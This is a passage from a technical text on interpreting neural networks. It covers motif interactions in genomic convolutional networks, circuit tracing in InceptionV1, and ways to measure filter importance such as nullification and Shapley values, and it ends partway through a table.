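The toy network pools over the whole sequence, so it can use only the presence of each motif. Pooling over shorter windows keeps some information about position, which allows many more rules for combining motifs. Biologists call such rules the grammar or syntax of regulatory DNA. *Quantifying the impact of genetic mutations on enhancer dynamics* (2025) describes a range of possibilities. At one end, each motif contributes independently and its placement hardly matters. At the other, activity requires a particular combination, spacing or orientation of motifs.

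A second-layer filter can require motifs to appear in a particular order and at a particular distance, even when each first-layer filter detects a whole motif. Suppose first-layer filters A and B each detect one motif, the pooling windows are 25 letters wide, and a second-layer filter has a positive weight for A in its first column and for B in its third. With a suitable bias, the second-layer filter responds only when both motifs are present and B's motif starts 26 to 74 letters after the start of A's. Without any change to the first-layer filters, swapping the two weights reverses the required order, and moving B's weight to the second column instead changes the required distance to 1 to 49 letters.

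Whole motifs, like fragments, lose their order only when they share a window. A network with large windows and readable filters may therefore still use coarse spacing between motifs, but a researcher cannot see this in the logos.

### Inserting motifs into random DNA

One way to find the rule is to give the trained network artificial sequences and compare its outputs. DeepSTARR's developers did this with their network, which predicts the activity of enhancers in the fruit fly *Drosophila*. Enhancers are stretches of DNA that raise the activity of genes. The network makes separate predictions for developmental enhancers and for housekeeping enhancers, which drive genes that most cells need.

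According to *EvoAug* (2023), DeepSTARR reads 249 letters with 256 first-layer filters of length 7, followed by three more convolutional layers and two fully connected layers of 256 units each. Each of the four convolutional layers is followed by max-pooling with windows of 2. The first-layer filters contain 256 × 7 × 4 = 7,168 weights, while the whole network has more than half a million, so a complete set of first-layer pictures would cover only a little over 1% of the weights. Because the pooling windows are so small, many of the filters probably also hold fragments.

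The insertion test avoids this problem because it uses only the input and the output. As *ExplaiNN* describes the procedure, DeepSTARR's developers placed one motif at the centre of randomly generated sequences and slid another motif along them. They then checked whether the output was higher than the motifs' separate effects would explain. In its simplest form, the calculation at distance d is

I(d) = f(A and B at distance d) − f(A) − f(B) + f(neither)

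where f is the network's output, averaged over many random backgrounds. This is the last bracket in the formula for two motifs, now measured separately at each distance. If the network uses only the presence of the motifs, I(d) is the same at every distance, although it need not be zero. If the network also uses spacing, I(d) changes as the motif moves. The averaging matters because any single random sequence may contain a chance site that affects the result.

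DeepSTARR's developers found that its output rose beyond the additive expectation when the two motifs were close together. *ExplaiNN* repeated the test with Dref, Ohler1 and Ohler6, three motifs associated with housekeeping genes. The negative control was the five-letter sequence GGGCT, which should have no particular relation to them. DeepSTARR's predictions depended on the distances between the three motifs. The same test on *ExplaiNN*'s own additive network gave curves similar to those for GGGCT, so the test itself does not produce the effect.

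Two copies of the same motif can also interact. DeepSTARR's output depended on the distance between two copies of Dref and between two copies of Ohler6, and *ExplaiNN*'s network showed the same dependence. For Ohler1, the two networks gave conflicting curves of output against distance. Both had learned from the same measurements, so at least one of them must misrepresent how the spacing of Ohler1 affects real enhancers. An insertion test reveals the rule a particular network uses, but only experiments on DNA can establish whether the same rule holds in cells.

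The test also has to include the right motifs. Twelve motifs form 66 pairs of different motifs and 220 triples, and each combination can occur at many distances and in several orientations. Testing only pairs can miss a rule completely. If a network responds only when A, B and C are all present, inserting any two of them into random DNA leaves the output unchanged, and I(d) is 0 for every pair. Researchers usually choose the motifs from a list they already have. Supplying that list is one sound use of first-layer pictures, provided the filters hold whole motifs.

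### Reading interactions from attention

An attention layer seems to offer a quicker route because it calculates a number for every pair of positions. For each position i, the layer compares i with every position j and obtains a score s(i, j). It then converts the scores into weights:

w(i, j) = exp s(i, j) / Σₖ exp s(i, k)

The new description of position i sums information from all positions in proportion to these weights. Researchers can print the weights as a table, called an attention map. If a convolutional layer has detected one motif at position i and another at position j, a large w(i, j) suggests that the network relates the two. Ghotra and colleagues note in their study of hybrid networks that interactions are harder to extract from recurrent layers.

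The map is useful only if the positions have a clear meaning. In the same study, Ghotra and colleagues argue that attention layers capture relations between motifs only when the convolutional layers have already learned whole motifs. Otherwise, the attention layers help assemble motifs from fragments, and a large weight may connect two halves of one binding site, which a researcher could easily mistake for an interaction between two proteins. The study did not test the attention maps, and the distances between motifs did not matter in its synthetic data.

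In *Uncovering Motif Interactions from Convolutional-Attention Networks for Genomics*, Ghotra, Lee and Koo (2021) tested whether researchers can recover interactions from such networks. On synthetic data, reading the attention map of one sequence at a time worked poorly. The maps were noisy and led to many false interactions with every network design they tried.

One reason suggested by the formula is that the weights for each position always add up to 1, so the layer must assign weight even if the sequence contains nothing relevant. Suppose position i can attend to three positions, and only the first holds a partner motif. If the scores are 2, 0 and 0, the weights are about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. If the partner is missing and all the scores are 0, each still receives a weight of about 0.33. A weight also shows only how much information the layer takes from a position. Later layers may ignore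 that information or use it to lower the prediction.

To reduce the false interactions, Ghotra and colleagues used GLIFAC, a global method that does not rely on the map of any single sequence. It robustly recovered the motif interactions across a wide range of network designs. This indicates that the networks had learned the interactions and that the single-sequence maps were a poor way to find them, although the data were synthetic, with cleaner interactions than in a genome. Tseng and colleagues instead changed the attention mechanism so that it directly shows where motifs occur in a sequence and how they are arranged.

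Researchers are still working out how to extract these rules. *Uncovering the Mechanistic Landscape of Regulatory DNA with Deep Learning* (Seitz, McCandlish, Koo and colleagues, 2025) describes motifs, their arrangement and the surrounding sequence as still hard to decode. Its framework, SEAM, searches for regulatory mechanisms in attribution scores, which measure how much each letter of a sequence contributes to a prediction.

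### Tracing the weights in an image network

Once researchers know what the earlier filters respond to, they can also interpret each weight in the later layers as a description of how two features are related. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, used this idea to study InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. They define a neuron as a filter in any layer together with its feature map, and a circuit as a set of neurons or other features and the weights that connect them.

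A simple example is a family of curve-detecting neurons in a layer called mixed3b. Each neuron responds to curved lines with a radius of about 60 pixels, at a different orientation from the others. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) follows this family through the network. The third convolutional layer already has neurons for small curves and for edges with short perpendicular lines. Its small-curve neurons also respond weakly to curves facing the opposite way. The next layer, mixed3a, has more developed curve detectors with the same weak secondary response, which is gone by mixed3b.

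A 5 × 5 grid of weights connects each early curve detector in mixed3a to each later one in mixed3b. When two connected detectors have similar orientations, the positive weights form a curve, so the later detector responds to short pieces of curve that lie along a longer one and point in roughly the right direction. When their orientations are opposite, the weights along the curve are negative, so a curve facing the wrong way lowers the later detector's activation. This probably explains why the secondary response disappears. A picture of the first layer cannot show how the network turns simple edges into a curve, because that arrangement is in these later weights.

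Olah and colleagues also found circuits that resemble the rules in the toy network. A car detector combines evidence of windows at the top of its field of view with evidence of wheels at the bottom, so their arrangement matters. The network also has separate pathways for dog heads facing left and right. Each pathway inhibits the other, and later neurons respond to either direction. Olah and colleagues compare this to exclusive OR because evidence for both directions at once partly cancels out.

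### Testing whether the reading is correct

People can easily read a plausible story into a grid of weights, so Olah and colleagues give seven kinds of evidence for the curve detectors. Some of it comes from how the neurons behave. An image optimised to activate one of these neurons as strongly as possible shows a curve. Photographs that activate it strongly contain curves at the expected orientation, and rotating them weakens its response while strengthening that of its neighbour in the family. Artificial drawings of curves also activate it strongly, but straight lines and sharp corners do not. Other evidence comes from the circuit itself, where the weights implement a method for detecting curves and neurons in the next layers use the results to detect circles and spirals.

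*Curve Detectors* contains the most detailed tests, many of them on a single neuron. Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand into curves, imperfect curves, opposing curves and unrelated images, without seeing how strongly each one activated the neuron. The images that activated it most strongly were reliably curves. Weak activations were far more common, and the images that produced them were harder to classify. When Cammarata and colleagues weighted each level of activation by its size and frequency, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the neuron's total activity. They attribute the rest to labelling mistakes and noisy images, and they found faint curves in many images labelled as unrelated. That explanation is reasonable, but Cammarata labelled the images and is also one of the researchers defending it.

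In stricter tests with artificial drawings, some simple curves activated the neuron up to 24 standard deviations above its average for photographs. The neuron responded most strongly to angles where they most resembled a curve, and rounding them off increased the response further. However, barely visible changes in orientation or curvature could shift the activation by several standard deviations, so "detects curves" describes the neuron's usual behaviour but not its exact output.

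Rebuilding a circuit is a more demanding test than describing it. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) set the weights of a small artificial network by hand, using the method they had found in InceptionV1. Its curve detectors responded to artificial curves across a range of radii and orientations much as InceptionV1's did. If they had misunderstood the main mechanism, the copy would probably have failed. However, the test cannot rule out additional mechanisms in InceptionV1, and Olah and colleagues acknowledge that they do not understand the role of many smaller weights. They suggest also predicting how editing a particular weight will change the network's behaviour, then checking the result.

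### Where tracing weights breaks down

Neurons that interact are often several layers apart. In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) handle this by multiplying the weights of successive layers, ignoring the activation functions between them. These "expanded weights" can give a simpler picture of a circuit. For example, one neuron in mixed3b combines several detectors that distinguish black-and-white areas from coloured ones. Its expanded weights show that together these detect an absence of colour at the centre.

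Ignoring the activation functions can also make a real connection disappear. Suppose a boundary detector has to respond when the amount of fine detail on the left of a patch, L, differs from the amount on the right, R. It can add two units:

ReLU(L − R) + ReLU(R − L)

This equals the size of the difference, whichever side has more detail. Without the two ReLUs, the sum becomes (L − R) + (R − L) = 0, as if detail had no effect. Voss and colleagues describe similar cancellation in InceptionV1's boundary detectors, where the expanded weights don't show the strong influence of neurons two layers back. They suggest examining particular images instead, or calculating the strongest effect one neuron can have on another.

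The weights between neurons are hard to interpret because many neurons respond to several unrelated features. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. If two connected neurons each respond to five features, the single weight between them represents 25 possible relations between features. Olah and colleagues also found that the network's car detector feeds into neurons in the next layer that mostly detect dogs. They suspect that spreading features across shared neurons lets the network use fewer neurons.

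Gorton (2024) re-examined the early layers of InceptionV1 with sparse autoencoders, additional networks that learn to describe a layer's activity using a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Gorton found that at least some neurons without a clear meaning help to represent features that people can interpret. Gorton also used them to find curve detectors that researchers had missed when they examined neurons one at a time, even though curve detectors are the most thoroughly studied family of features.

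Tracing weights is also slow. Cammarata and colleagues expected to spend a week on the curve detectors but spent months, although they say the main function of a neuron family is usually clear at a glance. Genomic networks are often smaller, which should make them easier to trace, but their max-pooling blurs the positional information that made InceptionV1's weight grids readable.

### When the effects simply add up

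Someone might object that a shallow network needs none of this analysis. For some networks, that is correct. If each filter's highest score goes straight to the output, the prediction before any final activation function is

c + w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + wₙmₙ

where m₁ to mₙ are the pooled scores of the n filters, w₁ to wₙ are their weights and c is a constant. The combination rule is addition, and a researcher can read the whole rule from the output weights. Those weights are not in the filter pictures, but printing them takes only a moment.

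Such a network cannot compute exclusive OR. For any sum of this kind, the outputs for "neither motif" and "both motifs" have the same total as the outputs for the two single motifs. Exclusive OR needs the first two outputs to be below some threshold and the two single-motif outputs to be above it, which would make the first total smaller. One hidden unit removes this restriction, as r did in the toy network. A network with a single convolutional layer may therefore still need the full analysis if a fully connected layer with ReLU units comes before the output.

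Even in an additive network, the effects of separate motifs on the final probability may not be additive. Binding models usually convert the sum into a probability with the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Suppose the sum is −4 without any motif and each of two motifs adds 3. The probability is then 0.02 with neither motif, 0.27 with either one and 0.88 with both. Adding the two separate effects to the starting probability would give only 0.52, so the motifs appear to cooperate although the network only adds their scores. An insertion test has to use the sum before the sigmoid to avoid this false result.

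A single long filter can also encode an interaction between motifs. If it contains two short motifs at a fixed distance and its bias is low enough, only a sequence with both gives a positive score. The network then adds up its filters' scores, but this filter's score already combines the two motifs with an AND. The filter's logo shows both motifs and the gap between them, but not that both are required.

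Whether an additive network is good enough depends on the data. *Quantifying the impact of genetic mutations on enhancer dynamics* compared how well a linear classifier and a residual network, a type of deep network, predicted enhancer activity in several cell lines, each lacking a gene. The residual network performed better on every measure, which the paper presents as evidence that the arrangement and context of motifs matter. The result fits that interpretation but doesn't prove it, because a deep network may also be better at recognising individual motifs. Comparing the residual network with an additive network that learns its own motif filters would isolate the effect of how the motifs are combined.

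## How much a filter matters to the prediction

The later weights determine how a network combines its features and how much each one counts. Suppose a network has one filter for GTG and one for CAC. It multiplies the first filter's pooled score by 3 and the second's by 0, then adds the results. Destroying the only GTG in a sequence lowers the output, but destroying the CAC doesn't change it. Both logos have three tall letters, so a viewer can't tell from them which filter affects the output.

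Training rarely makes an outgoing weight exactly zero, but a very small weight has nearly the same effect as zero. In a deeper network, even a filter with large outgoing weights can have no effect on the prediction, because the units that receive its scores may contribute nothing to the output.

### Why large weights do not mark an important filter

An important filter might be expected to have large weights, which would make it stand out in a picture drawn directly from them. ReLU networks give no such guarantee, because of the same rescaling that makes the numbers in a drawing of raw weights partly arbitrary. Let w be a filter's weights, b its bias, x the piece of input beneath it, and v the weight by which the next layer multiplies its score. For any positive number c,

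(v/c) · ReLU(c·w·x + c·b) = v · ReLU(w·x + b)

Setting c = 100 makes the filter's weights a hundred times larger, and c = 0.01 makes them a hundred times smaller, but every prediction stays the same. A measure based only on the filter's own weights would therefore give different values for networks that behave identically. So would a measure based only on the outgoing weights, since c changes them too.

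The exponential activation that Koo and Ploenzke tested has a similar problem, because adding ln c to the bias multiplies every score by c, and dividing v by c cancels the change. Many networks also use batch normalisation, which rescales each filter's output to a standard mean and spread, so the overall size of the filter's weights has practically no effect, even if the next layer is unchanged.

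In practice, large weights often do accompany important filters. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) cites research on pruning, the removal of filters to make a network smaller, in which the sum of a filter's absolute weights predicted well how much its removal would hurt performance. A common training penalty on the sum of all squared weights may explain this. If a filter's weights are multiplied by some factor and its outgoing weights are divided by the same factor, the penalty is lowest when both sets of weights have the same sum of squares. Filters with large weights then tend to have large outgoing weights too.

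That explanation depends on how the network was trained. In *Deciphering epigenomic code for cell differentiation using deep learning*, Ni and Su (2019) penalised only the weights of the fully connected layer so that the filters could grow freely. This kind of penalty does not tie the size of a first-layer filter to its effect on the prediction.

### Measuring influence by nullification

Researchers can measure a filter's importance more directly by nullifying it. They replace its output with a constant, so that the later layers receive no information from it, and record how the predictions change. Kelley, Snoek and Rinn (2016), in *Basset*, did this for their network, which predicts DNA accessibility from 600 letters of sequence. They set the filter's output to its mean over all nucleotides in the test set and calculated

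influence(k) = Σₜ ( Δp(k, t) )²

where t runs over the 164 cell types and Δp(k, t) is the change in predicted accessibility in cell type t after they nullified filter k. If nullifying a filter changed three predictions by −0.3, 0.1 and 0, its influence would be 0.09 + 0.01 + 0 = 0.10.

Squaring the changes stops increases in some cell types from cancelling decreases in others. It also gives large changes extra weight, so a change of 0.3 in one cell type counts as much as a change of 0.1 in each of nine. The total doesn't show which cell types changed or whether the filter had been raising or lowering the predictions.

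Later genomics papers vary the calculation. Ni and Su add up the squared changes across the test sequences. In *Biologically relevant transfer learning improves transcription factor binding prediction* (2021), Novakovsky, Saraswat and colleagues set the filter's output to zero and average the squared changes. The order of averaging and squaring matters. If a filter raises half of the predictions by 0.2 and lowers the other half by 0.2, averaging first gives an influence of 0, while squaring first gives 0.04.

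### Zero or the mean

The constant that replaces a filter's output can determine whether the filter appears influential. Suppose a filter outputs 5 at every position of every sequence. A unit in the next layer multiplies this output by 0.4 and adds a bias of −1, which gives 0.4 × 5 − 1 = 1. If a researcher replaces the 5 with zero, the sum falls to −1, ReLU turns it into 0, and the filter appears influential. If the researcher uses the filter's mean output, which is also 5, nothing changes and the measured influence is zero.

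The second answer is better if the question is how much the network relies on a pattern in the DNA. The filter's output never varies, so it carries no information about the sequence and acts only as part of the next layer's bias. *Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) uses the mean for a related reason, to preserve the average signal reaching the next layer.

However, Morcos and colleagues found that setting feature maps to zero did significantly less damage than setting them to their means. They compared the two methods by removing more and more feature maps from networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and used zero in their experiments as a result. One possible reason is that ReLU often outputs zero, so later layers have received that value many times in training, whereas they may rarely have received a feature map that equals its average everywhere.

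Mean replacement can also mislead if the mean is taken before max-pooling. Suppose a filter outputs 5 at one position in every pooling window of 25 and 0 at the other 24. After pooling, the next layer always receives 5, so the filter gives it no information. But the mean over all positions is 5/25 = 0.2, and replacing the whole feature map with 0.2 lowers the pooled value from 5 to 0.2. This makes the filter seem influential, just as zero replacement does. Taking the mean after pooling avoids this.

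### Which filters mattered in Basset

Kelley and colleagues plotted the influence of Basset's 300 first-layer filters against the information content of their motifs. They coloured each point by whether Tomtom found a match in CIS-BP, another database of protein binding motifs, at a q-value below 0.1. Tomtom found matches for 45% of the filters, or about 135.

Some filters that did not match a known protein were also influential. Several responded to the overall composition of the DNA, such as a high proportion of G and C. One detected CpG, a C followed directly by a G, which cells can mark chemically and which is common in some regulatory regions. Others responded to long runs of A and T, or to Cs and Gs that were not next to each other. Keeping only the filters that matched a protein would have discarded patterns that the network used.

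An influential filter may also lower the predictions. Kelley and colleagues inserted the AP-1 motif into the centre of random sequences. The motif usually raised the predicted accessibility, but runs of A and T beside the motif lowered it. Influence is a sum of squares, so it doesn't show whether a filter raises or lowers the predictions.

A single influence score for an AP-1 filter also averages over very different sequences, so it cannot show how strongly the filter's effect depends on the neighbouring letters. In one type of fibroblast, the mean prediction was 0.49 for sequences with the full AP-1 motif, 0.25 if a T came directly before the motif, and 0.10 if an A also came directly after it. Among test sequences that all had the motif near the centre, Basset still separated accessible from inaccessible ones with an average AU-ROC of 0.86, whereas a model that recognised only the motif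 would have scored 0.5.

### Counting the filters for a motif

Twelve of Basset's filters matched the motif of CTCF, a protein that helps organise the folding of the genome. This was more than for any other protein, and each filter covered a different part or variant of the motif. CTCF's motif was also the best predictor of accessibility across the cell types, so the number of filters might seem to measure importance.

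Koo and Eddy warn against judging a motif's importance by the number of filters that match it. One filter with an outgoing weight of 12 has the same effect as twelve identical filters with outgoing weights of 1, provided the next layer adds their scores. The count also depends on the motif's length. The CTCF site is 19 letters long, the same length as Basset's filters, so a filter that is shifted by a few letters misses one end, and another filter has to cover it. The AP-1 motif has only seven letters, so it can fit in one filter even when shifted. Basset had just four filters for AP-1, although Kelley and colleagues found that it was also highly influential.

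### Do sharper logos belong to more influential filters?

Ni and Su found no significant correlation between a filter's information content and its influence on the prediction, so a logo with tall letters can look more convincing than a faint one without its filter having more influence. They trained ten networks on data about histone marks, which are chemical tags on the proteins around which DNA winds. Four of the networks each predicted six marks in one type of human T cell, and the other six each predicted the cell type from one mark. Each network had 320 first-layer filters. Most filters had a moderate influence and a few had a large one. Filters that matched a known motif had about as much influence as those that did not.

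Ni and Su attribute the lack of correlation to the small number of strongly predictive positions in each motif. A simpler explanation is that information content measures how specific a pattern is, and a very specific pattern may contribute little to a network's predictions. Their method may also have hidden a real relationship. For each filter, they tried several activation cutoffs and kept the one that produced the highest information content, so the letter heights partly reflect that selection.

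They also compared influence with how well evolution has preserved the DNA at each motif's sites, which is measured independently of the network. Preserved DNA often has a function, so a positive correlation would suggest that the more influential patterns tend to be biologically useful. In the networks for the four marks associated with active genes, the correlations ranged from 0.17 to 0.43. In the four cell-type networks they were weaker, between 0.08 and 0.17, and not all were statistically significant. For one of the two marks associated with inactive DNA, the correlation was slightly negative. Influence is therefore somewhat related to biological function, but even the strongest correlation accounts for less than a fifth of the variation.

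### When filters can replace each other

Nullifying one filter at a time can miss a pattern on which the network depends heavily. Suppose two identical filters detect a motif and the next layer takes the maximum of their scores. When the motif is present, both filters output 1, so the maximum is 1. Removing either filter leaves the maximum unchanged, so each has an influence of zero on its own, but removing both reduces the maximum to 0.

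Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games, offer a way to divide the credit. Let N be the set of all n filters, and V(S) the performance of the network when only the filters in the set S are active. The Shapley value of filter i is

φ(i) = (1/n) Σ [ V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S) ] / C(n − 1, |S|)

The sum runs over every set S that leaves out filter i, |S| is the number of filters in S, and C(n − 1, |S|) is the number of sets of that size. We can get the same value by switching the filters on one by one, measuring how much performance improves when filter i is switched on, and averaging this improvement over all possible orders.

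The two identical filters can be added in two orders. In each order, the first filter raises the output from 0 to 1 and the second adds nothing. Each filter comes first once, so its average contribution is ½. The two averages sum to 1, the pair's full contribution.

Ghorbani and Zou justify the formula by three requirements. A filter gets a value of zero if adding it never changes the performance. Two filters get equal values if swapping one for the other never changes the performance. If the performance is the sum of two measures, a filter's value is the sum of its values for each measure. The Shapley value is the only way of dividing the total performance between the filters that meets all three requirements.

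Still, the Shapley value does not show how two filters work together. The table compares the maximum with two other rules that also output 1 when both filters detect their patterns.

| How the network combines the two filters | Loss after removing one | Loss after removing both | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum: either is enough | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| Sum: each adds ½ | ½ | 1 | ½ |
| AND: both are necessary | 1 | 1 | ½ |

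The Shapley values are the same in all three rows, but the loss after removing a single filter differs. A researcher needs both numbers to tell a filter that has a substitute from one that the network cannot do without.

Shapley values can also make a motif look minor if many filters detect it. If a motif contributes 0.6 to the performance and twelve interchangeable filters detect it, each filter gets only 0.05. A filter that alone detects a motif contributing 0.1 would rank above all twelve. To compare motifs, one has to add up the values of the filters that detect the same motif or nullify those filters as a group.

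Ni and Su looked for such relations by nullifying filters in pairs. For each pair, they fitted a formula that predicts the effect of nullifying both filters. The formula uses the effect of nullifying each one alone and an interaction term, whose coefficient can be positive or negative. To save time, they used 2,000 random sequences and only the 50 most influential filters in each network. This shortcut excludes the most redundant filters, because nullifying a filter that has a perfect substitute does not change the prediction.

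The interaction coefficient is also hard to interpret because the formula uses squared changes. If each of two filters lowers a prediction by 0.1 and their effects add up, the squared changes are 0.01 for each filter alone and 0.04 for both together. The squared change for both is twice the sum of the separate ones, even though the filters do not interact. Squaring alone could therefore produce a positive coefficient for any two filters that change the prediction in the same direction, although some of the reported interactions do match pairs of proteins that earlier experiments had linked.

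### Selective filters in image networks

Image researchers had long paid special attention to units that respond mainly to one class, such as a particular animal. Morcos and colleagues tested whether these units matter more than others. They used a fully connected network trained on handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer one trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For each unit, which in the convolutional networks means a whole feature map, they calculated

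selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the unit's average activity for the class that activates it most and μ_rest is its average activity for all other classes. A unit that averages 0.9 for cats and 0.1 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.8. A unit that responds equally to all classes scores 0, and one that responds to a single class scores 1.

They then set each unit to zero and measured how much the error on test images increased. In the digit network, a unit's selectivity was almost unrelated to the effect of removing it, with a rank correlation of 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 network the correlation was −0.428, so more selective feature maps tended to matter less. Nearly all of this negative correlation came from the early layers. A plausible reason is that a simple feature shared by many classes has low selectivity, but removing it makes all of those classes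 harder to recognise. In the ImageNet network, removing selective feature maps also did no more damage than removing unselective ones.

Morcos and colleagues concluded that studying highly selective units, or the images that best activate a unit, may give a misleading account of a network. This is only indirect evidence about first-layer filters, because they measured selectivity for classes but not for features such as edges. Their result therefore doesn't show that a filter whose picture shows a clear edge is unimportant.

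Later work complicated the conclusion. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, describe a 2018 replication in which removing single units gave the same result, but removing many units together suggested that selectivity was beneficial. Redundancy between units could explain the difference, as in the example with the maximum. They also cite Ukita (2018), who found that removing units strongly selective for orientation reduced accuracy more than removing weakly selective ones. Pictures of first-layer image filters mostly show orientation, so for this feature a picture may give some clue to a filter's importance.

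Leavitt and Morcos also objected to relying on removal, because removing a unit from a trained network shows whether that network uses it, but not whether a network had to develop such units. They therefore added a term to the training objective that increases or decreases class selectivity while the network learns. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) examined selectivity over the course of training and found that it is important for learning in the first few passes through the data. The early results of Morcos and colleagues hold for single units in trained networks, but do not settle whether selective units are useful during training.

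### A few critical filters among thousands

Ghorbani and Zou calculated Shapley values for all 17,216 filters before the final layer of Inception-v3, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. They replaced each inactive filter's output with its mean and did not retrain the network. They calculated the values on half of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images and kept the other half for testing.

Removing the 10 filters with the highest values reduced accuracy from 74% to 38%. Removing the top 20 reduced it to 8%, and removing the top 30 reduced it to chance. Removing 20 random filters had no effect on accuracy. A viewer who picked filters to view at random, as Ghorbani and Zou say people often do, would almost certainly miss the critical ones. Many of the 100 most important filters were in the early layers, and the early ones Ghorbani and Zou examined responded to simple properties such as white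 against black or vertical stripes against smooth surfaces.

They also compared Shapley values with measures that need less computation, including the size of a filter's weights, the size of its response and the loss after removing it alone. For four classes of objects, among them zebras and dumbbells, removing the filters with the highest Shapley values reduced recognition of the class more than removing the filters chosen by any of the other measures. This is consistent with the arguments about rescaling and redundancy. The comparison somewhat favours Shapley values, because they are calculated from the same kind of removal that the test uses.

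Some filters had negative values, which means the network performed better without them. Ghorbani and Zou demonstrated this with a smaller network that classified faces as male or female and made more mistakes on the faces of Black women. After they removed the filters with the most negative values, accuracy on these faces rose from 54.7% to 81.9% and fell only slightly on the original data. A sum of squared changes could have ranked the same filters as influential without showing that they reduced accuracy.

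### Cost and arbitrary choices

Nullifying filters one at a time takes a manageable amount of computation, although the network has to repeat its predictions for every filter. Basset has 300 first-layer filters and 71,886 test sequences, so this takes about 21.6 million predictions. That is roughly eleven passes through the training data, fewer than the network needed for training.

Testing combinations of filters takes far more computation. The 300 filters form 44,850 pairs, and an exact calculation of Shapley values would require about 2 × 10⁹⁰ sets. Ghorbani and Zou approximate the values by removing filters in randomly sampled orders. They stop each removal sequence once too few filters are left for the network to work, and they concentrate the remaining samples on filters whose place among the top 100 is still uncertain. Each shortcut reduced the computation about tenfold. On the face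 network, the values from concentrated sampling had a rank correlation of 0.988 with those from ordinary sampling.

A more serious objection is that influence depends on other choices besides whether a filter's output is replaced with zero or its mean, such as whether the change is measured in the predicted probability or in the sum before the sigmoid. Suppose removing a filter lowers that sum by 3. If the sum was 0, the probability falls from 0.50 to 0.05. If it was 6, the probability falls only from 0.998 to 0.953, and the squared change is about a hundred times smaller. Influence calculated from probabilities therefore gives little weight to sequences with predicted probabilities very close to 0 or 1.

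A filter's measured influence also depends on the choice of test sequences. A filter that changes 1% of the predictions by 0.5 has an average squared change of 0.0025, and so does a filter that changes every prediction by 0.05. The first might detect a rare motif and the second the general composition of the DNA. Doubling the share of test sequences with the rare motif would then double the first filter's average squared change without affecting the second's.

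Adding up the squares instead of averaging them also makes comparisons between networks risky, because the sum tends to grow with the size of the test set. Ni and Su report that influence rose across the networks for three successive stages of T cell development, and they interpret this as growing specialisation of the motifs. But the amount of data also rose across these stages, from about 460,000 marked regions to 980,000. The size of the data cannot be the whole explanation, since the network for the fourth stage had the most data and a lower influence, but averaging would have removed the doubt.

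Researchers can answer part of this objection by repeating the calculation with different constants, with and without the sigmoid, and on different sets of sequences. If a filter stays near the top of the ranking each time, its importance doesn't depend on one arbitrary choice. Comparing the filter with randomly chosen ones, as Ghorbani and Zou did, shows whether its effect is unusually large.

Leavitt and Morcos note in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) that a finished network learned its other weights while the missing unit was still there. Repeating the calculation does not address this problem. A network trained without a filter might learn to use another pattern and predict just as well. In Lee and Koo's network, for instance, nullifying the SRF filters would probably have made its predictions much worse. To find out whether the other five planted motifs could have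 supported the prediction, a researcher would have to remove SRF from the sequences and train the network again.

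## Which filter belongs to which class in multi-task classification

Basset makes a separate prediction for each of 164 cell types, but neither a filter's influence score nor its logo shows which of these predictions the filter affects. Koo and Eddy raise this as a general objection to filter pictures, writing that in multi-task classification "there is no correspondence between features and their respective class".

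### Three kinds of classification

A network for a single yes-or-no task has one output, such as the probability that a protein binds a sequence. In multi-class classification there are several labels and exactly one is true, as when every photograph shows either a dog, a cat or a car. The network usually converts its scores z into probabilities with the softmax function:

p(t) = exp z(t) / Σᵤ exp z(u)

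In multi-class classification, the class probabilities add up to 1, so raising one lowers the others. In multi-task classification, any set of labels can be true at once, and the network applies a separate sigmoid to each score. With 12 labels, a multi-class problem has 12 possible answers and a multi-task problem has 2¹² = 4,096.

Koo and Eddy's network performs a multi-task classification in the sense used here, because each of its 12 outputs has its own sigmoid and a sequence can contain several of the planted motifs. They loosely describe its training as a "multi-class logistic regression". *EvoAug* describes Basset's data more exactly as multi-task binary classification.

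Researchers can avoid having to assign filters to classes by training a separate network for each task. *Deep learning approaches for noncoding variant prioritization in neurodegenerative diseases* contrasts DeepBind, which consisted of hundreds of single-task models, with DeepSEA, a network that uses the same core layers to predict the results of 919 experiments.

### Swapping two outputs

The argument for Koo and Eddy's claim is short. Let h be the list of numbers that the last hidden layer produces for a sequence. The output for task t is

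p(t) = sigmoid( v(t) · h + c(t) )

where v(t) holds the output weights for that task and c(t) is its bias. Suppose task 1 is binding by SRF and task 2 is binding by MEF2A. If we exchange v(1) and c(1) with v(2) and c(2), the network gives its old SRF answer for MEF2A and its old MEF2A answer for SRF, whatever the sequence. Nothing before the output layer has changed, so every first-layer logo is the same as before. The 12 sets of output weights have 12! = 479,001,600 possible orders, and the same panel of logos fits all of them.

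A filter's class can sometimes be inferred, because only one of these orders makes the network accurate. In the planted-motif task, each output is named after a protein, so a filter that matches the SRF motif very probably serves the SRF output. But this inference relies on the motif database, the output names and the network's known accuracy. It doesn't work for Basset, whose outputs are cell types, because a logo can match a protein's motif but not a cell type. Koo and Eddy's sentence is therefore too strong if it means that no filter serves a particular class. A trained network may well have such filters, but their pictures don't identify the class.

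With a single yes-or-no task, every useful filter contributes to the same output, but visualising a filter still doesn't show whether it raises or lowers the probability of a "yes". Reversing the signs of all the output weights and the output bias turns every probability p into 1 − p, because sigmoid(−z) = 1 − sigmoid(z). The filters stay the same, but the network now predicts binding wherever it previously predicted none.

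### A table of filters against tasks

The missing information fits in a table with one row per filter and one column per task. To fill it in, a researcher nullifies filter k and calculates

E(k, t) = average over sequences of [ z(t) with filter k − z(t) without filter k ]

where z(t) is the output for task t before the sigmoid. A positive entry means that the filter raises the output on average, and a negative entry means that it lowers it. Here are three filters with very different roles:

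| Filter | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
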